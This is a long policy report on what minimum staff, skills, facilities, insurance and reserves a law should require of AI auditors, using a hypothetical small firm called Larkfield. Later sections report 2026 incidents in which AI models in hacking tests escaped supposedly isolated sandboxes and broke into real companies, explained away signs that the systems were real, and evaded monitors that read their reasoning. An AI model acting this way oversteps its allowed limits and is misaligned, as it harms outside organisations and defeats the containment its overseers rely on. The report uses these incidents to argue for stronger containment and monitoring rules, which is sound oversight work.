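Shapiro found that licensing may raise total surplus when clients can't observe how much professionals have invested in training. When clients can observe this, licensing is "Pareto-worsening", meaning that it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Certification can lead professionals to overinvest in training to impress clients, and the result can be worse than either licensing or no regulation. Both licensing and certification tend to favour clients who value quality highly over those who would have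 accepted something cheaper.

Clients can see some of an AI auditor's training. A client of Larkfield, for example, can read the CVs of its nine technical employees and look up anything they have published. But a DSIT and Alan Turing Institute study of AI auditors' skills found that providers trained people in-house because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use. Clients have trouble judging investment in in-house training, so Shapiro's argument for a minimum applies best to it. A rule requiring a diploma would not count that training and would push firms to pay for the courses they had found unhelpful.

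### Evidence from licensing and child care

Licensing rules have often done more harm than good. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) studied occupations that some US states license more than others. They estimated that licensing reduced the total benefit that workers and consumers get from an occupation by an average of 12 per cent, with workers bearing 70 per cent of the loss. Licensing seemed to improve what people bought, since consumers' greater willingness to pay offset 80 per cent of the price increase. The effects looked better in occupations that more states license. Because the estimate relies on differences between states, it provides little evidence about occupations that every state licenses, where the case for a licence is presumably strongest.

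Child care is a closer comparison for a resource requirement, because US states limit how many children each staff member may look after. *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care* (Hotz and Xiao, 2011) followed individual child care centres through data from 1987, 1992 and 1997. It controlled for changes over time and for lasting differences between states and, where possible, between centres, because a state with good child care might also be more inclined to pass strict rules. It found that regulation reduced the number of centres, especially in lower-income areas, and raised the quality of care, especially in higher-income areas. This fits Shapiro's prediction about who gains and who loses.

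The share of childcare centres with national accreditation, one of their measures of quality, can rise because centres improve or because the weaker ones close. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours deregulation, interprets the wider research as showing that strict staff-to-child ratios raise prices substantially with little benefit to observed quality. It cites an estimate by Diana Thomas and Devon Gorry that allowing one more child per member of staff lowers the price of centre-based care by 9 to 20 per cent. It also points out that parents may move their children to another kind of care when prices rise, so a study of the centres alone can miss part of the effect.

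A staff–child ratio is more like a minimum number of person-days per audit than a minimum firm size. A small centre can comply by enrolling fewer children, much as Larkfield could meet an audit-time rule by dropping a client. Strict rules still reduced the number of centres. A small firm could not meet a fixed headcount by taking on less work, so a headcount rule would probably cause more closures. If higher prices led some developers to skip voluntary audits, a rise in the average quality of the remaining audits would overstate the benefit of the requirement.

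### Who wants a minimum, and of what kind

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and the accounting firm EY, opposed California's SB 813 in a letter of 25 August. It called state designation of IVOs premature because California had not yet decided which uses of AI need an independent check or what an audit should examine. It also objected that the bill contained "few objective minimum qualifications". For example, applicants would not have to show a minimum level of experience, a record of comparable jobs, accreditation under a recognised framework, or independent validation of their methods.

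None of the four qualifications concerns headcount or money, but two favour existing firms, since a new firm can't have a record of comparable jobs. Independent validation of methods would be fairer to newcomers, if someone competent were available to do it. The two objections amount to recommending that California designate nobody until it can ensure rigorous qualifications. The association would rather have companies run their own risk-management programmes and impact assessments, so a delay would suit it.

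In a letter criticizing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent" and "lacking sufficient resources" for complex audits (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). They wanted auditors to have certified credentials and to face legal consequences for misconduct. If they are right about resources, a demanding minimum would leave very few auditors. Their evidence supports training and funding auditors at least as well as it supports excluding them.

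TechNet also worried about conflicting state schemes, citing an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. It was speaking for developers, but auditors would have a similar problem. A firm with twelve staff, such as Larkfield, would have to prove its competence separately in every state that wrote its own test, and the paperwork would take it about as long as it would take a firm of sixty.

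Supporters of a minimum requirement worry more about the consequences of not having one. The Alliance for Secure AI told the committee that there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI, and that the state needed a baseline. It preferred that experts update the criteria, because technical requirements written into a statute could become obsolete before anyone applied them.

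*AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) predicts that competition for customers will lower standards among the organisations that train and certify auditors, because easier courses are one way to be faster and cheaper. It calls for governments to set minimum training and credentials for auditors. The prediction is based on incentives, without data on whether courses have become easier. If it is right, a law that required only "a recognised credential" would lower standards faster, because auditors would have a reason to buy the cheapest one, so the law would also have to set requirements for the credential itself. The paper acknowledges that the supply of capable auditors already falls short of demand, and a minimum requirement would reduce it further, at least for a while.

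The opposite fear is capture, in which established firms shape a rule to keep competitors out. Leland made a version of this argument about professions that set their own standards. Another risk is that a voluntary scheme becomes a gatekeeper. *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, an article from the libertarian Reason Foundation about an early draft of the bill, warns that California's private certifiers could gain coercive power as FINRA did. FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, grew out of voluntary associations, and the federal government gradually gave it formal powers to make and enforce rules.

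### The UK's decision to wait

DSIT's roadmap described the quality of the services on sale as unclear, which is Leland's starting point. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. DSIT still put off accrediting firms because it judged the market "not yet mature enough" for either accreditation or the certification of audit processes to deliver their full benefits.

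Part of DSIT's reasoning was that assurance firms do very different things, which makes it hard to write general requirements. Certifying a process might also imply a consensus on best practice that doesn't exist, and certified firms would find it harder to change their methods as knowledge in the field improved. DSIT was also worried about cost, and pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval took six months to a year on average and many firms stayed out because of the expense. It thought even a regulated body for individual professionals might be premature.

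In June 2026 a government-backed consortium began drafting a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of skills and competencies, and a map of the information auditors need from their clients. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), these are meant to lead to a certification scheme for professionals, probably starting with AI auditors. techUK's *One year on* describes all three as still under way. techUK, a trade association, leads the consortium's industry group, and BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, chairs the consortium. BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals, and it offers a certificate in the ethical building of AI. An organisation that already sells qualifications may be good at writing a skills framework, but Leland's warning about who sets the standard applies to it as well.

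Accreditation has gone ahead where a usable standard exists. After accrediting its first group of firms to certify AI management systems, UKAS reported in 2025 that twelve more organisations were applying. So whether accreditation is premature depends on the task. A government could accredit auditors for one task and wait on another, such as testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, until experts agree on how to do it.

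The UK can also wait more easily than Illinois because British companies can mostly choose whether to buy AI assurance, and sceptical ones can decline. Illinois will require audits from 2028, whether or not the profession is ready.

### Conditions for a worthwhile minimum

The case for a minimum requirement is strongest when the people who depend on an audit neither choose the auditor nor get a lower price for accepting a worse one, as with compulsory audits of frontier developers. The case is weaker when a bank hires an evaluator to test a chatbot for its own use, because the bank would bear much of the loss from a poor test and can ask for references. Legal immunity for auditors, as in the FRONTIER Act, strengthens the case because victims lose their main way to get compensation from a careless auditor.

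A minimum requirement is justified only if what it measures predicts good audits. The assigned team's relevant knowledge is obviously connected to finding faults, but the link between an AI audit firm's headcount and the faults it finds is still largely a guess. If clients can observe what matters, publishing that information is usually better than excluding auditors, unless clients don't care about it.

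Enough auditors must also be able to meet the minimum. If twelve developers each need a yearly audit and the qualified firms can complete only eight a year, four developers will break the law even if they want to comply. A legislature should therefore estimate capacity before it sets the minimum or the start date, and phase in the audit requirement if capacity falls short.

Finally, auditors who already meet the minimum should not have the main role in setting it. The authority needs to consult established auditors because they know things it doesn't, but it should ask what each proposed requirement would have caught in a past audit. It should also be able to revise the minimum without a new statute.

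These conditions give a state with compulsory frontier audits good reason to require subject knowledge in the assigned team now, but little reason to require a minimum firm size. Where the title is voluntary, as with California's IVO, the state could begin by publishing each organisation's staff, methods and past work, and add a stricter minimum if customers or insurers began to insist on the title.

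## Setting a minimum number of staff

A state that sets no minimum firm size still has to judge whether an auditor has enough people for the work it takes on. An official reviewing an applicant's plan under the FRONTIER Act would face this question, as would a legislator considering a colleague's proposal for a 20-person minimum. Both can use the same calculation, which starts with the work an audit requires.

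### The calculation

1. List the audit's tasks, such as reading safety documents, interviewing managers, running tests, judging the results and writing the report.
2. Estimate the person-days for each task and add them up.
3. Fix the time window, meaning the working days between the auditor getting access and delivering its report.
4. Count the audits that will run at the same time.
5. Decide which roles one person may not combine. At the least, an audit needs a lead, a technical tester and a reviewer who took no part in the work.
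6. Divide the total person-days by the days each person can supply, round up, and add the reviewer.

As a formula:

staff = (person-days × simultaneous audits) ÷ (working days in the window × share of time available), rounded up, plus the reviewer

The share of time available allows for leave, training, sales and whatever else keeps people from audits.

Suppose one of Larkfield's clients needs an audit of 300 person-days within 60 working days, and Larkfield's people can spend 80 per cent of their time on audits. Each person can supply 48 days, so the audit needs 300 ÷ 48 = 6.25 people, which rounds up to 7. Adding the reviewer makes 8, and Larkfield has 9 technical staff, so it can do the audit. Two such audits at once would need 600 ÷ 48 = 12.5 people, or 13, plus the reviewer, which is more than Larkfield has.

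Larkfield could still audit all four clients every year if the audits came one after another, since four 60-day windows take up 240 working days. If a law gave every developer the same deadline, Larkfield could audit only one of the four.

For short audits, the number of separate roles determines the minimum. Under the formula, a 40-person-day audit needs one person and a reviewer, but it needs three if the lead and the tester must be different people. The minimum is the larger of the two numbers.

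Conflict-of-interest rules can also leave a firm short of staff. If California's rule on former employees kept two of Larkfield's engineers away from a client, six auditors and one reviewer would remain. The six auditors would supply 288 days in the window, 12 fewer than needed.

The other inputs matter just as much. The table changes one at a time.

| What changes | Staff needed, including the reviewer |
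| --- | --- |
| Nothing (one audit, 300 person-days, 60 working days, 80 per cent of time available) | 8 |
| Two audits at once | 14 |
| Window of 20 working days | 20 |
| Window of 120 working days | 5 |
| 60 per cent of time available | 10 |
| Three specialisms that can't cover for one another, 100 person-days each | 10 |

Someone who wanted a 20-person rule could therefore justify it by assuming a one-month window. Anyone who proposes a headcount should have to publish the inputs used to calculate it.

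The number of simultaneous audits is hard to fix in law because each auditor chooses how many clients to accept. Larkfield needs 8 people or 14 depending on that choice, which a legislature can't know in advance. The formula would be better used to limit workload, much as ISO/IEC 42006 sets audit time for each client. Larkfield would then have to turn down a second client in the same period, but it could stay open.

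### Published figures for person-days and cost

The 300 person-days in the example are invented. The most detailed published estimates are in *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), a longer version of *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), in which Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared audit systems in nine industries to work out who should audit advanced AI. The longer paper lists the tasks in an audit of one model, with the number of people and weeks for each. Eleven experts supplied the estimates: three from AI developers, three from regulators' audit teams, two from universities and three from non-profits that audit AI.

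The experts gave figures for early 2024 and for one to three years later, assuming the risks turned out to be high. The table uses the later figures, which cover 2025 to 2027. It converts them to working days, at five a week and 20 a month, and applies the formula with a 60-day window and 80 per cent of time available.

| Kind of audit | Person-days | Staff for one audit, including the reviewer |
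| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance (risk and quality management) | 25 to 190 | 3 to 5 |
| Training data | 55 to 190 | 3 to 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 70 to 180 | 3 to 5 |
| Governance and cybersecurity together | 95 to 370 | 3 to 9 |
| Model evaluation, all types of test | 935 to 8,580 | 21 to 180 |

The invented figure of 300 seems reasonable for an audit of governance and cybersecurity together, which is probably the closest match to an Illinois audit. Larkfield could do such an audit even at the top of the range. The figure is far too low for a full model evaluation. Eight people at Larkfield would take about seven months to complete even the smallest evaluation, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

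Most of the staff time in a model evaluation goes to four kinds of test: attempts by specialists to misuse the model, tests of what it can do with extra tools, studies of how people use it, and studies of its wider effects on society. The experts thought each would take 10 to 100 people working for a month. Because the estimates vary tenfold, a legislature could use them to justify almost any headcount. Larkfield could still do part of the work. Stein and colleagues assume that up to a dozen auditors might be necessary to collect evidence on a single threat. A dozen auditors working for a month would be 240 person-days, which five people and a reviewer could supply in 60 working days.

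These figures are rough. Adding up the low ends and the high ends of many estimates exaggerates the total range, because the tasks are unlikely to all fall at the low end or all at the high end. The developer might do some of the listed work, such as documenting its own procedures. The experts were also guessing about models that did not exist yet.

A recent investigation shows how much a small team can review. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI let outsiders study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, or at most 18 person-days, plus whatever they did elsewhere. They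 reviewed about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

METR took no payment, but in six days on site its three people used about $400,000 of free API credits, which pay for the use of OpenAI's models. That is roughly $22,000 per person-day. In the 2024 estimates, engineers who build AI models earn $150,000 to $182,000 a year on average. If such an engineer spends 192 days a year on audits, 300 person-days cost between $234,000 and $284,000 in salaries, before overheads. The people best able to test frontier models probably earn more. Even so, Larkfield might spend less on salaries for an entire audit than METR used in credits in six days.

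The investigation was much narrower than an annual audit. It covered seven agreed questions, and the investigators could not query the main model involved. Their pace also depended on OpenAI, which raised their rate limit on its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute at METR's request.

The resources a developer provides can affect how much labour an audit needs. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to do three audit tasks, varying each network's size, the number of queries it could make, and how much of the audited model's internals it could see. For measuring whether a model treats two groups differently, queries and size mattered more than access to internals. For detecting a developer that substitutes false answers for the model's real ones, access was decisive. To some extent, an auditor could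 make up for less of one resource with more of another.

The experiment suggests that an estimate of person-days should state what access the auditor will have, because an auditor who can't look inside a model may have to spend longer testing it from outside. It doesn't show how many extra staff would make up for less access, because it did not vary the number of staff and two of the tasks used small models that the researchers had built themselves.

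Copying staffing levels from other industries works less well. The 2024 study did this for government regulators, scaling their staff to the size of the American AI industry, then about $25 billion. It estimated fewer than 30 people based on accounting, and between 1,250 and 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity, which about 40 people regulate today.

### What a staffing rule should count

Michigan's HB 4668, introduced in 2025, would require an auditor to employ or contract people with expertise in corporate compliance and people with technical expertise in the safety of foundation models, according to the memo *AI Audits*. It sets no minimum headcount. A rule that names roles suits an audit better than a headcount, because twenty lawyers with no technical expertise would not satisfy it. It is also nearly as easy to check, since the auditor can supply a name and a CV for each role.

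Under a rule that requires named roles, one resignation can put a small firm in breach. If Larkfield's only biologist leaves, the firm is in breach until it finds another. The same departure might not breach a headcount rule, since a firm of 60 with one biologist would still have 59 people. A drafter could require the auditor to report the vacancy at once and stop the affected work, and give it perhaps three months to fill the role before it loses its status.

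Allowing contractors makes this easier and avoids some wasteful hiring. In the example with three specialisms, each needs 100 person-days, and two employees can supply 96. Larkfield could hire a contractor for the remaining four days in each field instead of a third employee. METR's investigation also used a contractor, a person from Redwood Research who made up a third of the team and would not have counted under a rule limited to employees.

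Contractors are less reliable than they look on an application, because three auditors may list the same chemist and need her in the same month. The rule should count the days a contractor has committed in writing. Like the EU's rule for notified bodies, it should also require auditors to have employees who can judge the contractors' work. *AI Audits* recommends that a large accounting firm act as lead auditor, control the client relationship and sign the report, with a specialist evaluator as a named subcontractor.

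Degrees are an easy way to check skill, and for some roles they are good evidence. Someone judging whether a model's advice would help to make a nerve agent should probably have formal training in chemistry. A degree is weak evidence of skill in testing AI agents, because the methods are newer than most people's degrees. Past work is better evidence, such as evaluations the person has designed, faults they have found, or software they have written for testing models, but an assessor needs enough skill to tell good work from bad. A sensible rule would accept either a relevant degree or a record of comparable work, and require the lead tester to have the record.

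The published estimates make a single staffing rule for all audits hard to defend. A minimum of 21, the bottom of the range for a full model evaluation, would exclude firms that can do a governance audit with three to five people, while a minimum of five would let a firm offer full evaluations that it couldn't finish. Stein and colleagues list different specialists for different kinds of audit, including compliance auditors for governance, security professionals for cybersecurity, and both subject experts and machine-learning experts for attempts to misuse a model. Brundage and colleagues suggest an accreditation programme with tiers and "specialty endorsements", which would allow a different staffing rule for each specialty. Larkfield could then hold an endorsement for cyber tests alone. But too many specialties would mean more paperwork, and some dangers might not be covered by any of them.

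### Evaluation work done by AI agents

The METR investigators could cover so much material because they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages. They listed this delegation as a limitation. The agents made errors that took some time to find, and they often failed to highlight the most important findings. Their work was difficult to check because both the data and the agents' reports were hard to interpret.

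Agents have also taken over routine testing of commercial software. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026), 19 agents carried out an evaluation in two rounds, taking two to seven minutes each. Nobody intervened on individual items, though people still decided what the system should check. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested an agent that writes evaluations for other agents. On the first attempt, 65 per cent of its evaluations ran and produced substantive results. Someone would have to repair the rest, and an evaluation that runs may still measure the wrong thing.

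Judging results is harder to automate. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared four automatic evaluators with human judgements on 2,160 test episodes. None of the automatic evaluators of policy compliance did better than a simple baseline. Human labellers found 11 cases in which an agent committed to an action too early. The AI judges passed 9 to 11 of them, so an auditor relying on these judges would have missed most or all of these errors.

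Human judgement can also be unreliable. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 interviews conducted by an AI interviewer. Two people who reviewed the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the system's estimated improvement of 0.53 over about five months. A safety audit is a different task, but this result supports having a second person re-score a sample of the tests. This need not require more staff. If re-scoring added 20 person-days to Larkfield's 300, the audit would need 6.7 people, which still rounds up to 7.

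Automation also creates work. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports that practitioners who used auditing agents wanted to know whether the agents' attacks were up to date, whether their suggestions had become repetitive, and how reliably they detected problems. It recommends that auditors record which versions of the agents and prompts they use and test them periodically. The list of person-days should include these tasks.

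AI agents could greatly reduce the staff an auditor needs. In the 2024 estimates, judging the evidence and managing the project take only 100 to 500 of the 935 to 8,580 person-days in a full model evaluation. If agents did all the rest, the staff needed would fall from between 21 and 180 to between 4 and 12. Current agents are too unreliable for that, and checking their work would take up some of the time saved. But the minimum could fall by four fifths or more as tools improve, which is another reason to keep the number out of the statute. Headcount is already a poor measure of how much evidence an auditor can collect, though it is a better measure of how much the auditor can check if the people counted are competent to do so.

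### How a headcount rule goes wrong

A firm that lacks an expert can pay one to be listed in its application, even if the expert does no work for the firm. If a biologist agreed to this with five auditors, each application would look fine by itself, so the authority needs a single list of the experts named by all applicants. If the five firms each claimed 60 days of her time, the total would be 300 days, more than the roughly 240 working days in a year. An inspector can also look for her notes in the audit files and ask her to explain one of the findings. Appearing on several applications does not prove wrongdoing, because a real contractor may have several clients.

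A firm can also hire people just to reach the minimum. Larkfield could meet a 20-person rule by adding eleven low-paid recruits to its nine technical staff. An inspector should check when the recruits joined and what they have done since. If all eleven started in the month before the application and the original nine still do nearly all the audit work, the firm probably hired the eleven only to meet the rule.

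The inspector could also detect this from Larkfield's total workload. Four audits of 300 person-days each take 1,200 person-days a year. Nine people with 192 available days each would be using 69 per cent of their audit time, but twenty would be using only 31 per cent. New staff still in training would produce the same pattern, so the inspector should return after a year to check whether they have started doing audits.

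Both checks depend on time records, which an audit firm can falsify. An inspector can compare them with the developer's records of who entered its building or logged in to its systems, which are harder for the firm to alter.

Inspecting a single firm won't reveal that the threshold is outdated. The authority has to collect the actual person-days for each kind of audit, along with how much of the work AI agents did, and compare them with the estimate behind the rule. If the typical audit fell from 300 person-days to 200, the formula would require 6 people, and a rule that still required 8 would exclude capable firms. If it rose to 500, the formula would require 12, and firms with only 8 would start to deliver late or leave out tests. A statute could avoid both problems by containing the formula and requiring the authority to publish new inputs every year.

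## Setting minimum facilities, security and funds

An auditor cannot easily borrow competent staff, but it can rent most other resources a rule might require, or use the developer's. For each requirement, the rule's drafter has to decide which failure it would prevent and whether the auditor must own the resource or only have access to it.

### Model weights and confidential material

The most valuable thing an auditor could leak is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the risks of each kind of access that developers give outside evaluators. It was written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google and advice from 39 experts, some of whom work for AI developers. It rates permission to alter a model's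 internals as the most dangerous, because an intruder could use it to remove safeguards. Querying a model and reading evaluation results carry the lowest overall risk, but the paper still rates the chance of accidentally exposing those results as high. So even if Larkfield never handles weights, it may hold results that list a model's weaknesses.

For every category of risk, Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for the technical controls, such as logins that expire automatically and computing environments that block data export. The developer and the evaluator share responsibility for screening staff, storing and destroying test records, and checking the evaluator's security before it gets access.

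This division suggests a modest minimum for most auditors. If the weights stay on the developer's systems, requiring Larkfield to build secure storage for them would be expensive and protect nothing. Larkfield does need screened staff, strong logins and encrypted storage for its own notes, which a firm of twelve should be able to afford. Only an auditor that wants to run weights on its own machines should have to prove that it can protect them.

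Login security matters because intruders can get in through an outside supplier's account, whether the supplier is large or small. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its restricted Mythos model through a vendor's environment (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*).

### The 2026 incidents in outside tests

AI agents can act on computers without step-by-step instructions, so evaluators test them in isolated environments, called sandboxes, to keep them from doing harm outside the test. This isolation failed in several hacking tests in 2026, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into the systems of real organisations. Irregular, a security-testing company with offices in Israel and the United States, ran all of these tests.

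In each test, the model was supposed to attack a fictional target on a closed network, but the network was connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic started looking after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a different test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents going back to April. Anthropic's later assessment added a fourth, from January, that the first search had missed.

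OpenAI reported a case in one of Irregular's environments on 4 August, according to ComplexDiscovery, and Meta's case was public by 7 August. Google's model broke into three companies in May. Irregular told Google at the end of July, but Google said nothing publicly until the *Wall Street Journal* asked in September, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026).

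All four developers and Irregular traced the incidents to the way the tests were set up. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said both could have caught it by checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the incidents to human error, including a fictional company name that matched a real web address. Google said its model stopped once it recognised the systems as real, and that Google did not consider the episode misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions (Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026)).

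Anthropic also first described its cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It later put more of the blame on the models, because they had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. It still concluded that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

Irregular says that the problem came from a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario in each of its first three incidents. The Record noted that Irregular had not said how many incidents there were. An authority could settle such questions only if evaluators had to keep their logs and hand them over on request.

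### Whether they support a facility requirement

The incidents are good evidence for strict containment rules, but they don't support a minimum size or budget. Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery, and its clients included some of the world's richest AI companies. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. The institute said the attempts failed and it had found no real-world harm.

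None of this shows that small evaluators are safer, because there is no comparable record of small firms running the same tests. Irregular also appears to run a great many simulations, so its incidents may result from the number it runs as well as from carelessness.

A rule should require evaluators to check, before every evaluation, whether the test machines can reach the internet, and to keep a signed record of the check. That check would have exposed the fault at Irregular immediately. A rule that evaluators "shall have an isolated test environment" would not have helped, because Irregular had an environment that was meant to be isolated, and neither it nor Anthropic knew that it was open. An official visiting once a year would probably have seen the same paperwork they did. Watching a few test runs would have been no better. By Irregular's count, the models went astray in fewer than 1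 in 10,000 advanced simulations, so an inspector who watched 100 runs would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of seeing it happen.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, sets out practices for every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Evaluators should run tests without internet access by default, confirm the isolation each time, and have the model try to escape under close supervision before the test begins. They should also check that each task is solvable, because agents that can't complete a task often look for a way around it. Each prompt should state what is off limits, and a live monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds.

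A small firm could follow all of these, though live monitoring takes work. Irregular points out that hacking tests naturally fill the logs with suspicious activity, so ordinary security tools also flag legitimate steps. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the incidents, the live ones caught the behaviour reliably. Those that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the case that worried Anthropic most, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. A rule should therefore require a monitor that can stop a run in progress.

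A permanent ban on internet access would make some tests less useful because real attackers use the internet. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes essential for a realistic test. The company has nonetheless cut off all access until it has a new way to contain the models, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). A better rule would allow access only when the evaluator can show that it will detect and halt a run that goes beyond its target.

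Time pressure may also have contributed. Irregular says that its evaluations usually have a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. A developer in a hurry has little reason to allow another day of checks, so the law should also forbid developers to set deadlines that leave no time for verification.

Evaluators could rent a sandbox or work in the developer's, but developers' sandboxes also fail. Anthropic found misconfigurations in its own sandboxes that models had used, though none led to a breach outside them. A developer that hosts the test can also watch it, which is a drawback if the test is meant to surprise the model.

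### Calls for evaluator standards

After the incidents, several people in the industry asked for common rules. Irregular called for an urgent discussion of internet access during testing and promised a white paper on best practice. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the rival testing firm Gray Swan, told Semafor that evaluators who followed every existing best practice would probably still need new ones. Matthew Mittelsteadt, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was more critical and called keeping models off the internet a matter of "basic control measures".

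Both may be right, because blocking internet access is basic, while containing a model that looks for unknown flaws in its sandbox is a newer problem. OpenAI's models escaped through such a flaw in the Hugging Face case. A rule could require the basic checks now and leave containment of the most capable models to a technical standard that an authority can update.

That standard is not ready to cite. A July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves the configuration of sandboxes to other guidance. Anthropic's list is more specific, but Anthropic is a customer of the evaluators the list covers. If each developer writes its own list, each can decide who is fit to test its models, and Larkfield might have to satisfy four versions. A legislature could avoid both problems by having a public body adopt one list after hearing from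 evaluators.

Evaluators should also have to report incidents directly to the authority. Irregular says it timed its report to follow public comments by its customers, out of respect for their processes. Google argued that its case did not warrant disclosure because it had caused no harm. If evaluators had to report within, say, seven days, the authority would have known about the open connection by early August, whatever the client preferred.

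### Computing power and laboratories

An evaluator with too little computing power may wrongly report that a model can't do something because it ran too few attempts. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 100 attempts, an evaluator has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing a success in 50 attempts and a 99 per cent chance in 500. The rule should therefore cover the number of attempts, which the evaluator can report, rather than the number of computers it owns.

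Owning computing hardware would often be pointless, because a closed model runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's hardware, and the evaluator pays to use it or gets free credits. At the rate of METR's Hugging Face investigation, 30 person-days would use nearly $670,000 of credits. If Larkfield had to hold that sum in advance, the rule would favour rich auditors. Requiring developers to supply a reasonable amount of computing would avoid the problem, provided the auditor decides how to use it and the developer can't cut it off because of a bad result. NTIA has backed making more computing power available to researchers and businesses, which would reduce auditors' dependence on developers.

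With a biological laboratory, an evaluator can test whether a novice succeeds at growing a virus with a model's help, while a written test can show only whether the model knows how. NAAIMES describes such studies as measuring whether AI improves people's ability to carry out tasks compared with what they could do without it. An evaluator that relies only on written tests might overrate a model that gives good answers but leaves beginners stuck, or underrate one that helps them fix their errors.

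Few evaluators would use a laboratory often enough to justify owning one, and a badly run laboratory is dangerous. A university or commercial laboratory that already has trained staff and safety approvals could do the work under contract, using harmless organisms. Only auditors that offer laboratory studies should be required to have a signed agreement with such a laboratory. Larkfield, for example, does not need a laboratory to test hacking skills.

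### Liability insurance

Insurance ensures that people harmed by a careless auditor get some compensation, but a requirement for "appropriate" cover, as in the AI Act, doesn't specify how much is enough.

Professional liability insurance mainly pays clients who lose money through bad advice. The organisations that the models broke into in 2026 were not clients of anyone in the test, and their losses would more naturally fall under cyber insurance. A rule that requires only "professional liability insurance" could therefore leave them out, as could a policy that excludes deliberate hacking exercises. The rule should name the harms that the insurance must cover, including damage to outsiders during a test.

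Requiring a minimum amount of insurance burdens small firms more than large ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $10 million of cover costs $120,000 a year and that Larkfield's four clients each pay it $1 million. That premium would be 3 per cent of Larkfield's income but only 0.6 per cent of the income of a firm that earns $20 million. Insurers often charge larger firms more, which narrows the gap but may not close it.

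A higher minimum would do little to cover catastrophes. If a missed danger caused $1 billion of damage, the $10 million policy would cover 1 per cent of it. Insurance is better suited to the costs of ordinary accidents, such as cleaning up after a test that escaped its test environment, and the minimum should be based on those costs.

Liability policies for auditors usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, even if the work was done earlier. An auditor that closes and stops paying premiums therefore loses protection for its past audits unless it buys an extension. The law should require an extension, perhaps for as long as the auditor must keep its records. It should also specify what happens if no insurer will sell the cover, because the requirement would then amount to a ban on auditing. Possible substitutes include a bank guarantee and cover under the developer's own policy.

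### Financial reserves

Without a reserve, an auditor that runs short of money might collapse halfway through an audit, leaving the developer without a report and a liquidator in charge of confidential files. Hurel and colleagues list contractual controls that include a duty to destroy data, which would help protect the files even if the firm had no money left.

A reserve also makes it easier to deliver bad news. Suppose Larkfield has an income of $4 million a year and costs of $3.6 million. If it offends a client and loses $1 million of work a year, it will run at an annual loss of $600,000 until it replaces that work. A reserve of three months' costs, or $900,000, would cover that loss for a year and a half.

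However, a new firm can't spend a $900,000 reserve on hiring. A regulator could let firms build up the reserve over three years, or accept a funder's guarantee instead. It should not expect the reserve to improve a firm's work, since Irregular's $80 million did not stop its tests from reaching the internet.

### Limits on income from one client

A regulator could limit an auditor's dependence on its clients by capping the share of income that comes from any one of them. With a 15 per cent cap, an auditor would need at least seven clients, because six could supply at most 90 per cent of its income. Larkfield has four clients, each paying a quarter of its income, so it would fail however good its work was.

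To comply with the cap by growing, Larkfield would need three more clients and the staff to serve them. Seven audits of 300 person-days each take 2,100 person-days a year. At 192 days per person, that requires 11 people, or 12 with the reviewer, and Larkfield has nine technical staff. The cap in effect sets a minimum headcount.

The table repeats the calculation for other caps, assuming equal fees, audits spread evenly over the year, and auditors with no other income. The last column covers a hypothetical market of twelve large frontier developers that each hire one auditor.

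| Cap on income from one client | Fewest clients | Technical staff needed | Most auditors the market can support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 per cent | 2 | 5 | 6 |
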